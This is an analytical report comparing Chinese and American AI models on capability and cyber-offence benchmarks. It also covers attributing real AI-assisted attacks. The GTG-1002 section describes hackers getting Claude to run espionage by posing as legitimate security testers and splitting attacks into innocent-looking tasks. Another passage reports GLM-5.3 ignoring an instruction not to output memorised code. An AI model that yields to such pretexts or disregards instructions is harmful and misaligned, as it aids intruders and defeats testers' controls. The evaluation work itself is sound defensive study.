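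p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. For the V4 Pro report, those results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

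CAISI then converts ability into points, on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Chess ratings work the same way. For a model of ability A and a task of difficulty D, both in points, the formula becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. A task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time has a difficulty of 1260, which is 460 points above V4 Pro's ability. V4 Pro's odds of solving it are 10^(−460/400), or about 0.07, which is a chance of about 7 per cent. A task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time is 199 points above V4 Pro's ability, so V4 Pro has about a 24 per cent chance of solving it.

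| Model | Ability (points) | Chance on a task GPT-5.5 solves half the time | Chance on a task Opus 4.6 solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 50% | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 18% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 7% | 24% |

Dividing a gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains each month converts the gap to months. CAISI drew a straight trend line through the leading American models but did not state its slope, which can be roughly estimated from the rest of the report. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which puts GPT-5 near 800 points in August 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 1260 eight and a half months later, so the frontier gained about 460 points, or 54 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's deficit of 460 points equals eight and a half months. This is not an independent check, because the slope came from the same two models, but the rate can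 also convert other point differences into time. For example, CAISI's 95 per cent margin of ±28 points for V4 Pro is about two weeks in either direction.

Dividing V4 Pro's deficit in points by the frontier's monthly gain gives the lag only if that gain is the average since American models were last at V4 Pro's level. Opus 4.6 scored 999 points in February 2026. If it was close to the American frontier at the time, the frontier gained about 33 points a month between August and February and about 100 a month between February and April. V4 Pro's deficit equals 14 months of progress at the slower rate and four and a half at the faster rate. Neither figure is the lag, because neither rate is the average over the whole period. A straight trend line averages out these changes of pace, so the lag an analyst reads off the line can differ from one counted back to a particular model.

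The choice of benchmarks matters much more than the ±28-point margin. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4 Pro's, or nearly 290 points. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult science questions, its odds were only 1.3 times V4 Pro's, or about 50 points. Both conversions are crude because they treat every task in a benchmark as equally hard, which makes gaps look smaller than they are on CAISI's scale. The margin accounts for luck on the tasks in the suite, but not for the possibility that another competent tester might have picked different tasks.

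### One model, several lags

The published comparisons for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give quite different lags for the same model. CAISI named the American models that GLM-5.2 resembled but gave no lag in months, so the months in those rows come from release dates.

| Model | Test | Comparable older model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
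| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | none (below Sonnet 4.5) | at least 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
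| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the tests cover. For its July report, CAISI fitted one ability scale to all its benchmarks and another to the hacking benchmarks alone. GLM-5.2 did relatively well at hacking and relatively badly at software engineering. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, it scored 42 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 4.6 in May. Results like that lower its overall ability estimate to that of a model from December 2025. Task length also matters, because both Chinese models fall further behind on the 32-step range than on short tasks.

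Two models with similar ability can score differently on the same test. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of the puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, whereas Opus 4.6 had solved 46 per cent in May. CAISI still judged their cyber capabilities similar, presumably because its cyber scale also draws on other tests and the margins of error on the puzzle scores are wide.

A government worried about hacking should use the cyber figures rather than the overall ones. GLM-5.2's overall lag is about two months longer than CAISI's cyber comparison supports, so using it would overstate how much time defenders have. CAISI published no separate cyber lag for V4 Pro, so the best public estimates for that model are the British ones of five months on short tasks and at least seven on a long attack.

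### What the calculation assumes

CAISI's formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, so a model with more points should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance variation. Opus 4.6 has 199 more points than V4 Pro, yet V4 Pro beat it on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics competitions in CAISI's table. On one of these, OTIS-AIME 2025, Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent and V4 Pro scored 97. Given Opus 4.6's score, the formula predicts that V4 Pro would score around 79 per cent if all the problems were equally hard, and below 92 per cent in any case. V4 Pro is good at mathematics and much weaker at hacking puzzles, and its 800 points are an average of the two.

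CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. It may predict well on average across 35 models but still fail for a model with an unusual mix of strengths. Analysts can look for such cases in the task-by-task results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that a model that fails easy tasks while passing much harder ones is behaving strangely, even if its total score looks ordinary. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the data the method is normally used on. A national school exam has thousands of students who learn more or less independently, whereas CAISI has 35 models, several of them successive versions from the same few companies.

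The weights are also a judgement. In the V4 Pro report, CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each subject equally. This keeps mathematics from dominating the result just because it has three tests. But it also counts abstract puzzles as much as hacking, and a government interested only in cyber attacks would give most of the other subjects little weight.

The subjects tested also changed. In May, abstract reasoning was one of the five, and V4 Pro's result in it came from a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, on which it scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. The 15 benchmarks behind CAISI's overall chart in July included ExploitBench, which was new, but no test of abstract reasoning. The estimates of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2 therefore come from different sets of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 may well be closer to the frontier than V4 Pro was, but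 some of the two-month difference could be due to the absence of abstract reasoning.

V4 Pro's cyber score has a further weakness because CAISI partly estimated it with IRT. The estimate is reasonable if the puzzles the model attempted were typical and a single ability explains its results, but it can't be evidence for a single ability because it assumes one. CAISI also did not say whether it based the estimate on V4 Pro's hacking results alone or on its general ability. If it used general ability, the model's skill at mathematics would have contributed to its hacking score. The July report gives standard errors for the other cyber scores but not for this one.

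UK AISI and CAISI used only ExploitBench to measure Kimi K3's hacking ability. The wider margin of error they gave its cyber score accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for skills that ExploitBench doesn't test. GLM-5.2's results show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Opus 4.8's odds of success were about one and a half times GLM-5.2's on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and more than twice GLM-5.2's on ExploitBench. If CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 only on ExploitBench, it would have looked further behind than it did on CTF-Archive-Diamond. For the same reason, K3 could be more or less capable than its ExploitBench score suggests. The two institutes sensibly did not report a lag in months for K3.

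### Release dates and restricted models

Both methods measure the time between release dates, because outsiders seldom know when a company finished a model. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, this makes the Chinese companies look closer than they are. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months, excluding Mythos, because Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on a public index in April 2026 and Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53. (The releases were in fact about two and a half months apart.) Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in-house in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at around six months.

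The best date to use for each model when measuring the gap depends on the purpose. Someone comparing the skill of two countries' developers would use the date each model was finished, if the companies disclosed it. A defender would use the date each model reached its users. For an open-weight model, that is the day the weights became available, which for Kimi K3 was due to be up to 11 days after its launch.

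Whether restricted models are included affects the lag less than one might expect. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro covered only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced for selected users about three weeks earlier. In July, CAISI tested Mythos Preview alongside the public models and no longer described its chart as limited to public releases. It defined a frontier model as one with higher ability than any earlier model "released by developers from that country", which leaves unclear whether a release to a few dozen companies counts.

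Adding Mythos Preview to the frontier would not change GLM-5.2's lag under the matching method, because its closest match would still be Opus 4.6. On CAISI's chart, it would tilt the trend line upwards, which could change a lag somewhat. It would also considerably widen the gap in points between GLM-5.2 and the best American model. An official can therefore read that the lag is steady at a few months while the capability gap is growing, which is what one should expect if American progress speeds up.

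### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

The eight-month figure for V4 Pro drew immediate criticism. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race, according to a US government benchmark* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed to an independent index from the research firm Artificial Analysis that showed a steadier gap than CAISI's chart. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has promoted American AI in its press releases. A less charitable reader could say that CAISI wrote the tests on which it found American models to be best.

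V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older, on six of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table. It scored higher on four of them, one point lower on GPQA-Diamond and five points lower on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. On the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. Without those three, an analyst could easily have reported a lag of two or three months, much as DeepSeek's own figures suggested. CAISI developed CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench itself, and it has not made PortBench public, so nobody outside CAISI can repeat that test.

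CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance. That rules out selective reporting, but the original list could still have been biased, because CAISI already had some idea from its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models of where a Chinese model would do badly. The July report uses a different list of subjects and does not repeat the statement about committing in advance.

The better defence of the eight-month figure is that the three disputed benchmarks are the ones that can still distinguish between strong models. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90 per cent on the mathematics competitions, so even a large difference in ability could barely show in those scores. Two of the disputed benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are also less likely to have leaked into training data. Such contamination raises a model's score without making it more capable.

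Evidence from outside the US government supports this. Tveit Ihle measured about 110 gaps between open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models gave much the same result. He suspects that developers of open-weight models fail to filter benchmark questions out of their training data, train for the tests, or both. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he says that Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, to look close behind, but it calls their models genuinely strong and rejects the idea that overfitting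 explains their position.

Private benchmarks can exaggerate the gap too. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own servers. Tveit Ihle also notes that OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and that companies' services had processed some of the ARC-AGI questions during testing. Both would tend to raise the scores of closed models. His study overlaps with CAISI's, since both use ARC-AGI-2, and none of his benchmarks is mainly about hacking. It supports eight months as an estimate of V4 Pro's general lag on hard, unfamiliar tasks, but only weakly as an estimate of its lag in hacking.

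In May, CAISI promised to publish a fuller account of its method "in the near future". The most detailed account so far is the one-page appendix to its July report on GLM-5.2. In it, CAISI added its definition of a frontier model, explained that its trend lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first leading model built to reason at length before answering, and disclosed that it fits cyber separately. The joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later referred readers to earlier publications, and CAISI does not appear to have published a separate account since. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a longer statistical report from the same institute, came out in February, before the promise, and covers uncertainty in benchmark scores in general.

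That report sets a useful standard. According to the research lab Future Ethics, its core advice to evaluators is to disclose which statistical model they use and what it assumes, and sometimes to show results from more than one. CAISI has named its statistical model and disclosed many of the assumptions. But it has not published the slope of the trend line, the task-by-task results, or how it fits partial credit on ExploitBench into a formula designed for pass-or-fail results. It also has not shown what the lag would be with different weights or a different set of subjects. Those alternative results would be the most useful to publish, because readers could see whether V4 Pro's eight-month lag would shrink to seven months or to three.

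## Tests by developers, rival companies and security researchers

Developers, their competitors, security firms and universities also test Chinese models. They sometimes publish before any government does, and some measure things no government has reported on. Most have something to gain. A developer wants customers and investors, a competitor may want customers or new regulation, and a security firm wants attention for its products. Their numbers may still be accurate, but these interests affect which tests they run and which results they publish.

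### Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, outsiders could not yet download the model, so the company's own figures were the main evidence about it. Z.ai had investors to impress as well as customers. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and CAISI noted in July that it was planning a second listing in Shanghai. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had edged out Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities but trailed it at building exploits. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the scores on three cyber benchmarks:

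| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (% of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours (tasks solved out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead on CyberGym is effectively a tie. It amounts to about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance. GLM-5.3 is clearly behind the American models on the two exploit benchmarks, although it did far better than GLM-5.2, which has the same base model.

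Sources also disagree about which Anthropic model these scores belong to. eWeek called it Mythos 5, while Axios called it Fable 5 and Z.ai labelled the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The fallback is presumably a second model that takes over some requests, so part of the score may belong to that model. Z.ai describes how it ran GLM-5.3 on these benchmarks but mentions no runs of the American models, so it probably took their scores from other publications.

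### Why finding a flaw and exploiting it give different rankings

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses flaws that automated testing had already found in open-source programs. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis on an IT company's blog, points out that the model only has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, which monitoring software then detects. Press reports often describe the benchmark instead as a test of finding vulnerabilities. The difficulty depends heavily on how much the model is told. One older model solved 3 per cent of tasks with the least information and 17 per cent with the most. Z.ai does not state in its model card which level it used, and four days after the announcement GLM-5.3 was not yet on the CyberGym team's leaderboard.

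A CyberGym task ends when the model triggers a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a report from Anthropic, explain that triggering a flaw shows only that it can be reached, not that an attacker could do harm with it. To do harm, the attacker must turn the flaw into reliable control over the program, usually in several stages and against defences designed to prevent this. Small differences in reliability between models grow over those stages. If one model completes each stage 95 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent, the first will complete eight stages in a row 66 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent.

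Cheng and colleagues found this kind of spread on ExploitBench in May. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past a protective layer inside V8. A test that only checks whether a model can trigger a flaw therefore gives similar scores to models of very different ability. In Z.ai's table, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, but in CAISI's ExploitBench test, Opus 4.8 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Epoch AI similarly says that Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 in building exploits was hard to see at first because both models were near the maximum score on many older benchmarks.

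Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at reviewing code and at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This description suited Z.ai, which was presenting the model as a tool for defenders, but the company's own scores support it. Governments worried about attacks should give the exploit scores more weight, because lists of known flaws are public but an attacker still needs a working exploit.

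### Checking what developers report

CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and the joint US–UK test two weeks later gave it 24.4. Z.ai's table also lists 24.4, but this is probably the joint test's measurement rather than an independent one. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2 when CAISI tested the model, and its notes on ExploitBench describe only a run of GLM-5.3. Its score for Kimi K3, 32.2, also matches the joint test. Z.ai most likely copied both scores from the joint test or from a source that the joint test also used.

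The two measurements of GLM-5.2 differ by more than three times the standard error CAISI reported. Unless the institutes changed the set-up or the scoring, this is further evidence that the reported margin was too narrow.

Z.ai did not exaggerate GLM-5.3's result on this benchmark, as a comparison with two outside tests shows. Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent, the Japanese institute 52.1 after correcting its settings, and CAISI about 61 in September. Z.ai's counting rule was generous, because it ran each task three times and credited the model with every flag it captured in any run. The Japanese testers made only one attempt at each flaw and still came within about two points. CAISI also took the best of three attempts, and its higher score may be due to the harness. Z.ai ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whereas CAISI's July set-up sent extra prompts during a run. Cheng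 and colleagues explain that these prompts encourage a model to continue if it stops too early and warn it when its budget is running out.

An accurate score can still mislead if the test limits time, because some models run faster than others. ExploitGym has a two-hour limit, and Z.ai adjusted each model's running time to the speed at which companies typically serve it, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. At those speeds, K3 needs roughly six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 does in two. Speed is a real advantage to an attacker in a hurry, and under the time limit GLM-5.3 leads by 105 tasks to 36. When the two are compared at a similar amount of text, its lead shrinks by about half, to 105 tasks against 70.

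The choice of benchmarks can mislead even more. It largely explains why DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro lagged by two months, whereas CAISI found a lag of eight. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond and did not accuse the company of misreporting, but DeepSeek's report did not include the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind. One of them, PortBench, is available only to CAISI, so DeepSeek could not have run it. PortBench results also did not support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

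A government should not conclude that a model is weak just because its developer reports no hacking scores. Z.ai at first reported none for GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model of its time.

Claims about flaws in real software are harder to check than benchmark scores. Z.ai opened a public register listing 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and Axios reported that it credited them to its GLM models in general. When noze looked at the register on 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and the rest were under embargo, so outsiders could examine only about 2 per cent. The security company Clouditera had submitted 1,364 of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities had submitted hundreds more. The total therefore measures the work of a large programme of people and tools, and is weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do alone. Anthropic's count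 of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview has the same weakness, because many organisations worked with the model to find them.

How carefully people check findings before counting them also matters. noze cites a search for new flaws by CyberGym's creators, in which manual review of 759 crashes confirmed 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Z.ai's register will become better evidence as the embargoes end, because software maintainers will then have confirmed or rejected more of the entries.

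The Chinese security company 360 has made a bolder claim with less support. It described Tulongfeng, a tool for finding vulnerabilities automatically, as China's equivalent of Mythos but gave no test results, NDTV reported in June 2026. Security products like Tulongfeng often combine an AI model with conventional scanning software. Even good test results would not show how capable the underlying model was, or necessarily that it was Chinese. Foreign governments have reason to find out who uses Tulongfeng and which flaws it has found, but the claim alone should not change their estimate of Chinese models.

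### Anthropic's test of a competitor

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues concluded that malicious actors now had access to a model with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. Anthropic is not a neutral tester. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company sells closed models, is considering a stock-market listing and has been calling for regulation. A dangerous open-weight model from China strengthens its case for regulation. But the result could also hurt its business, because it shows customers that a free model comes close to one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

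Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The test covers 41 flaws, so each model presumably made ten attempts at each one. The success rates are 12 and 14 per cent, a difference that could easily be luck, so the test does not show that either model is better.

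These rates look low beside Anthropic's result in May, when Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. This is mostly because the May test counted a flaw if any of six attempts succeeded. If all the flaws were equally hard, a model that succeeds in 14 per cent of attempts would be expected to exploit about 24 of the 41 at least once in six attempts. The expected number would be lower if some were much harder, so the two results are compatible. The same calculation for GLM-5.3 gives at most about 22 flaws. The Japanese test is a rough check on GLM-5.3's rate, which predicts about five complete exploits from a single attempt at each flaw. The Japanese institute found seven, well within the range of chance.

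Anthropic also used a private benchmark of attacks on compiled programs. GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program's execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and Mythos Preview did so in 6. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in none. These numbers are too small to rank the models with confidence. If two equally capable models had four successes between them, one of them would have all four about one time in eight.

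GLM-5.3 looks further behind on ExploitGym, which covers V8, the Linux kernel and many smaller programs. In May, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks within two hours. In Z.ai's August test, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 in the same time. The results are only roughly comparable because the two companies ran the tests separately and the number of tasks differed slightly. Still, GLM-5.3 solved about a third fewer tasks, so its near-equality on V8 may not hold for other software.

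In Z.ai's own table, GLM-5.3 scores more than 20 points below Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on ExploitBench, so matching Mythos Preview did not put it at the frontier. This fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, and Kumari reports that Anthropic considered its own findings broadly consistent with CAISI's.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for previously unknown flaws, and found several. Unlike in ExploitBench, the model could not have memorised reports of these flaws, because none existed. But experts guided the work, so the result shows only that GLM-5.3 can help skilled people find new flaws. Without a count of failed sessions, it doesn't show how often the model would do so.

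For governments, the most useful part of Anthropic's work is a second measurement on a public benchmark. They can download GLM-5.3 and repeat its half of the comparison, but repeating the other half requires access to Mythos Preview. In the May study, Anthropic ran its own models and gave the full transcripts to ExploitBench's creators, who verified the results. Governments could ask any company that compares a competitor's model with its own to have its results verified the same way.

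### Security firms and universities

Irregular, an AI security research company, tested both GLM-5.2 and its successor. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found GLM-5.2 technically strong on short, well-defined tasks, but the model completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. It often got through reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to build on that progress. Irregular placed it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but considered it less reliable. CAISI and UK AISI also rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6 on hacking, and UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 fell further behind on long attacks. The estimate for GLM-5.2 is unusually well supported because three organisations reached much the same conclusion using largely different tests.

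GLM-5.3 did better, completing 3 of 13 scenarios at least once each in October 2026. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That suggests GLM-5.3 was up to eight months behind closed models on long attacks, or less if it matched a later closed model. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test. The two tests were not identical, but the difference is too large to explain by the choice of scenarios alone.

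Academics have tested long attacks on a much larger scale. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a method that automatically built 1,148 simulated networks from 287 different chains of attack. Each model had one attempt per network, limited to one hour and 300 turns. Kimi K3 completed 56 per cent of the attacks, GLM-5.2 41 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36 per cent. The three models had ranked in the same order on UK AISI's range "The Last Ones", with only a handful of attempts, so the order is probably right. The only American model in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 24 per cent, but this is weak evidence of what the best American models could do, because GPT-5.6 Sol was much stronger.

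Those scores come from the easiest version of the test, in which the researchers told the models which publicly known flaws the networks contained. When given the least information, GLM-5.2 succeeded 11 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 8 per cent. The study acknowledges that the models may have done better when told the flaws partly because they remembered information about them. But a real attacker can often learn much about a target's software by scanning it, so neither version is obviously more realistic.

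A test by the evaluation company Vals suggests a much smaller gap between open-weight and closed models. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that DeepSeek's model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks across two simulated company networks. Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model available only to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The gap may have been smaller because the models followed multi-step instructions, whereas in Irregular's scenarios they had to choose the attack route themselves. The Vals result therefore applies mostly to attackers who already have a plan and want cheap help carrying it out.

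### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In a separate test described in its October report, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The most important finding for other testers came from a review of the transcripts, which showed that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered version and notice the difference, even if it would have missed the same flaw in unfamiliar code. In some runs the memory gave an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already found, so the figure does not mean that four-fifths of the successes were worthless.

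Irregular told the model not to output remembered code, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the model has already memorised the code. Help Net Security reports that Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too. Memorisation may therefore distort comparisons between countries less than it distorts absolute scores, unless one country's developers train more heavily on the relevant code.

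Government tests may have the same problem. Both cyber benchmarks in CAISI's July table are public, and CAISI reported no private hacking test. If open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public hacking tests than on private ones, as Tveit Ihle found on general benchmarks, CAISI's cyber comparisons understate the gap. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 agree with those of Irregular and UK AISI, which suggests that any such effect was modest for that model. Nobody has shown the same for GLM-5.3, whose scores rose much faster.

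A model can also succeed through a different flaw from the one the testers intended. noze reports that models on ExploitBench captured between 36 and 83 per cent of their flags through the intended flaw. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to exclude successes through other flaws, which reduced Mythos Preview's total from 226 to 157. The lower number better measures how well a model exploits a particular flaw, but the higher one may be more useful for estimating danger, because an attacker doesn't need to use a particular flaw.

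Testers can make models rely less on memory by using material newer than the models. In May, Cheng and colleagues tested attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, using only cases that became public after the models' training data ended, which left just 12. The Israeli company A Security instead built new web applications, each with planted flaws and working defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, matching or beating all five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application had 14 flaws, so first and second place differed by one flaw, 13 against 12.

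The models also had a lot of help in this test, because they worked inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents, which gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, but it failed every task on Anthropic's benchmark of compiled programs. Both results may be correct, since following up leads on a website and taking control of a compiled program require quite different skills. A government that saw only one of these results would badly misjudge the model.

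## Evidence from real attacks

Tests do not settle whether hackers can use a model against a real target. Investigations of real attacks help to answer that question, and since late 2025 several have identified the AI model involved. To use them as evidence about foreign AI, an analyst has to establish separately which model was used and who was operating it. The best-known Chinese espionage case involved an American model, and one person probably carried out at least one campaign from China.

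### How investigators identify the model and the operator

The company that runs a closed model can see its misuse best, because it can examine the requests and replies and measure how fast they arrive. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A company's logs leave little doubt about which model the hackers used, but they don't include anything the hackers did with another company's model.

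They are much weaker evidence of who the customer was. Hackers steal API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill an account for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys, hiding among the traffic of the keys' owners.

Investigators sometimes find the hackers' own servers, with prompts, transcripts and settings still on them. If genuine, these files are strong evidence, though the settings record only the model that the hackers requested, which may not be the one they got. Anthropic found a criminal reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A hacker who bought from it would have left files that wrongly named Claude.

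Traces on a victim's machines usually identify at best the harness, not the model it used. Many recent attacks involve ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, advised defenders to search for a particular folder and for commands containing "artx". But ARTEX has no model of its own, and iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that it can apparently connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface.

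When the Israeli company Dream investigated an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, it similarly could not determine which model the AI agents used, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Up to eight agents had worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems and compromised at least 85 accounts.

Code style is the weakest evidence. Unusually tidy comments or calls to functions that don't exist may suggest that a model wrote a piece of malware, but models from different companies write similar code, and people can edit it. Speed is better evidence of automation. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX can exceed 1,500. But speed alone doesn't show which model was used either.

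To identify the operator, investigators compare the servers, malware, targets and working habits with those of earlier campaigns. In a series of attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the security company Kaspersky found Chinese comments in the scripts, use of a Chinese internet service, and server restarts mostly during business hours. These clues suggest that the operator speaks Chinese, but they do not show that the operator works for the state. Skill used to be another clue, because few individuals could run a large campaign. Anthropic no longer considers it reliable, since AI models now let individuals do work that once needed a team.

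### GTG-1002 and the doubts about it

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in its own logs in September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. Their framework also divided each attack into small tasks that looked innocent in isolation.

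Claude scanned the targets, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at "a handful" of the roughly thirty targets.

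Anthropic inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At peak times Claude carried out several operations a second, which is convincing evidence of automation. The percentage is less certain because Anthropic does not define a unit of work. Claude's share could be close to 100 per cent if measured by commands, but would be much lower if measured by important decisions.

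Outsiders also cannot check the account, because the report gives no server addresses, malware samples or other technical indicators and does not explain why Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since the report recommends that defenders use more AI.

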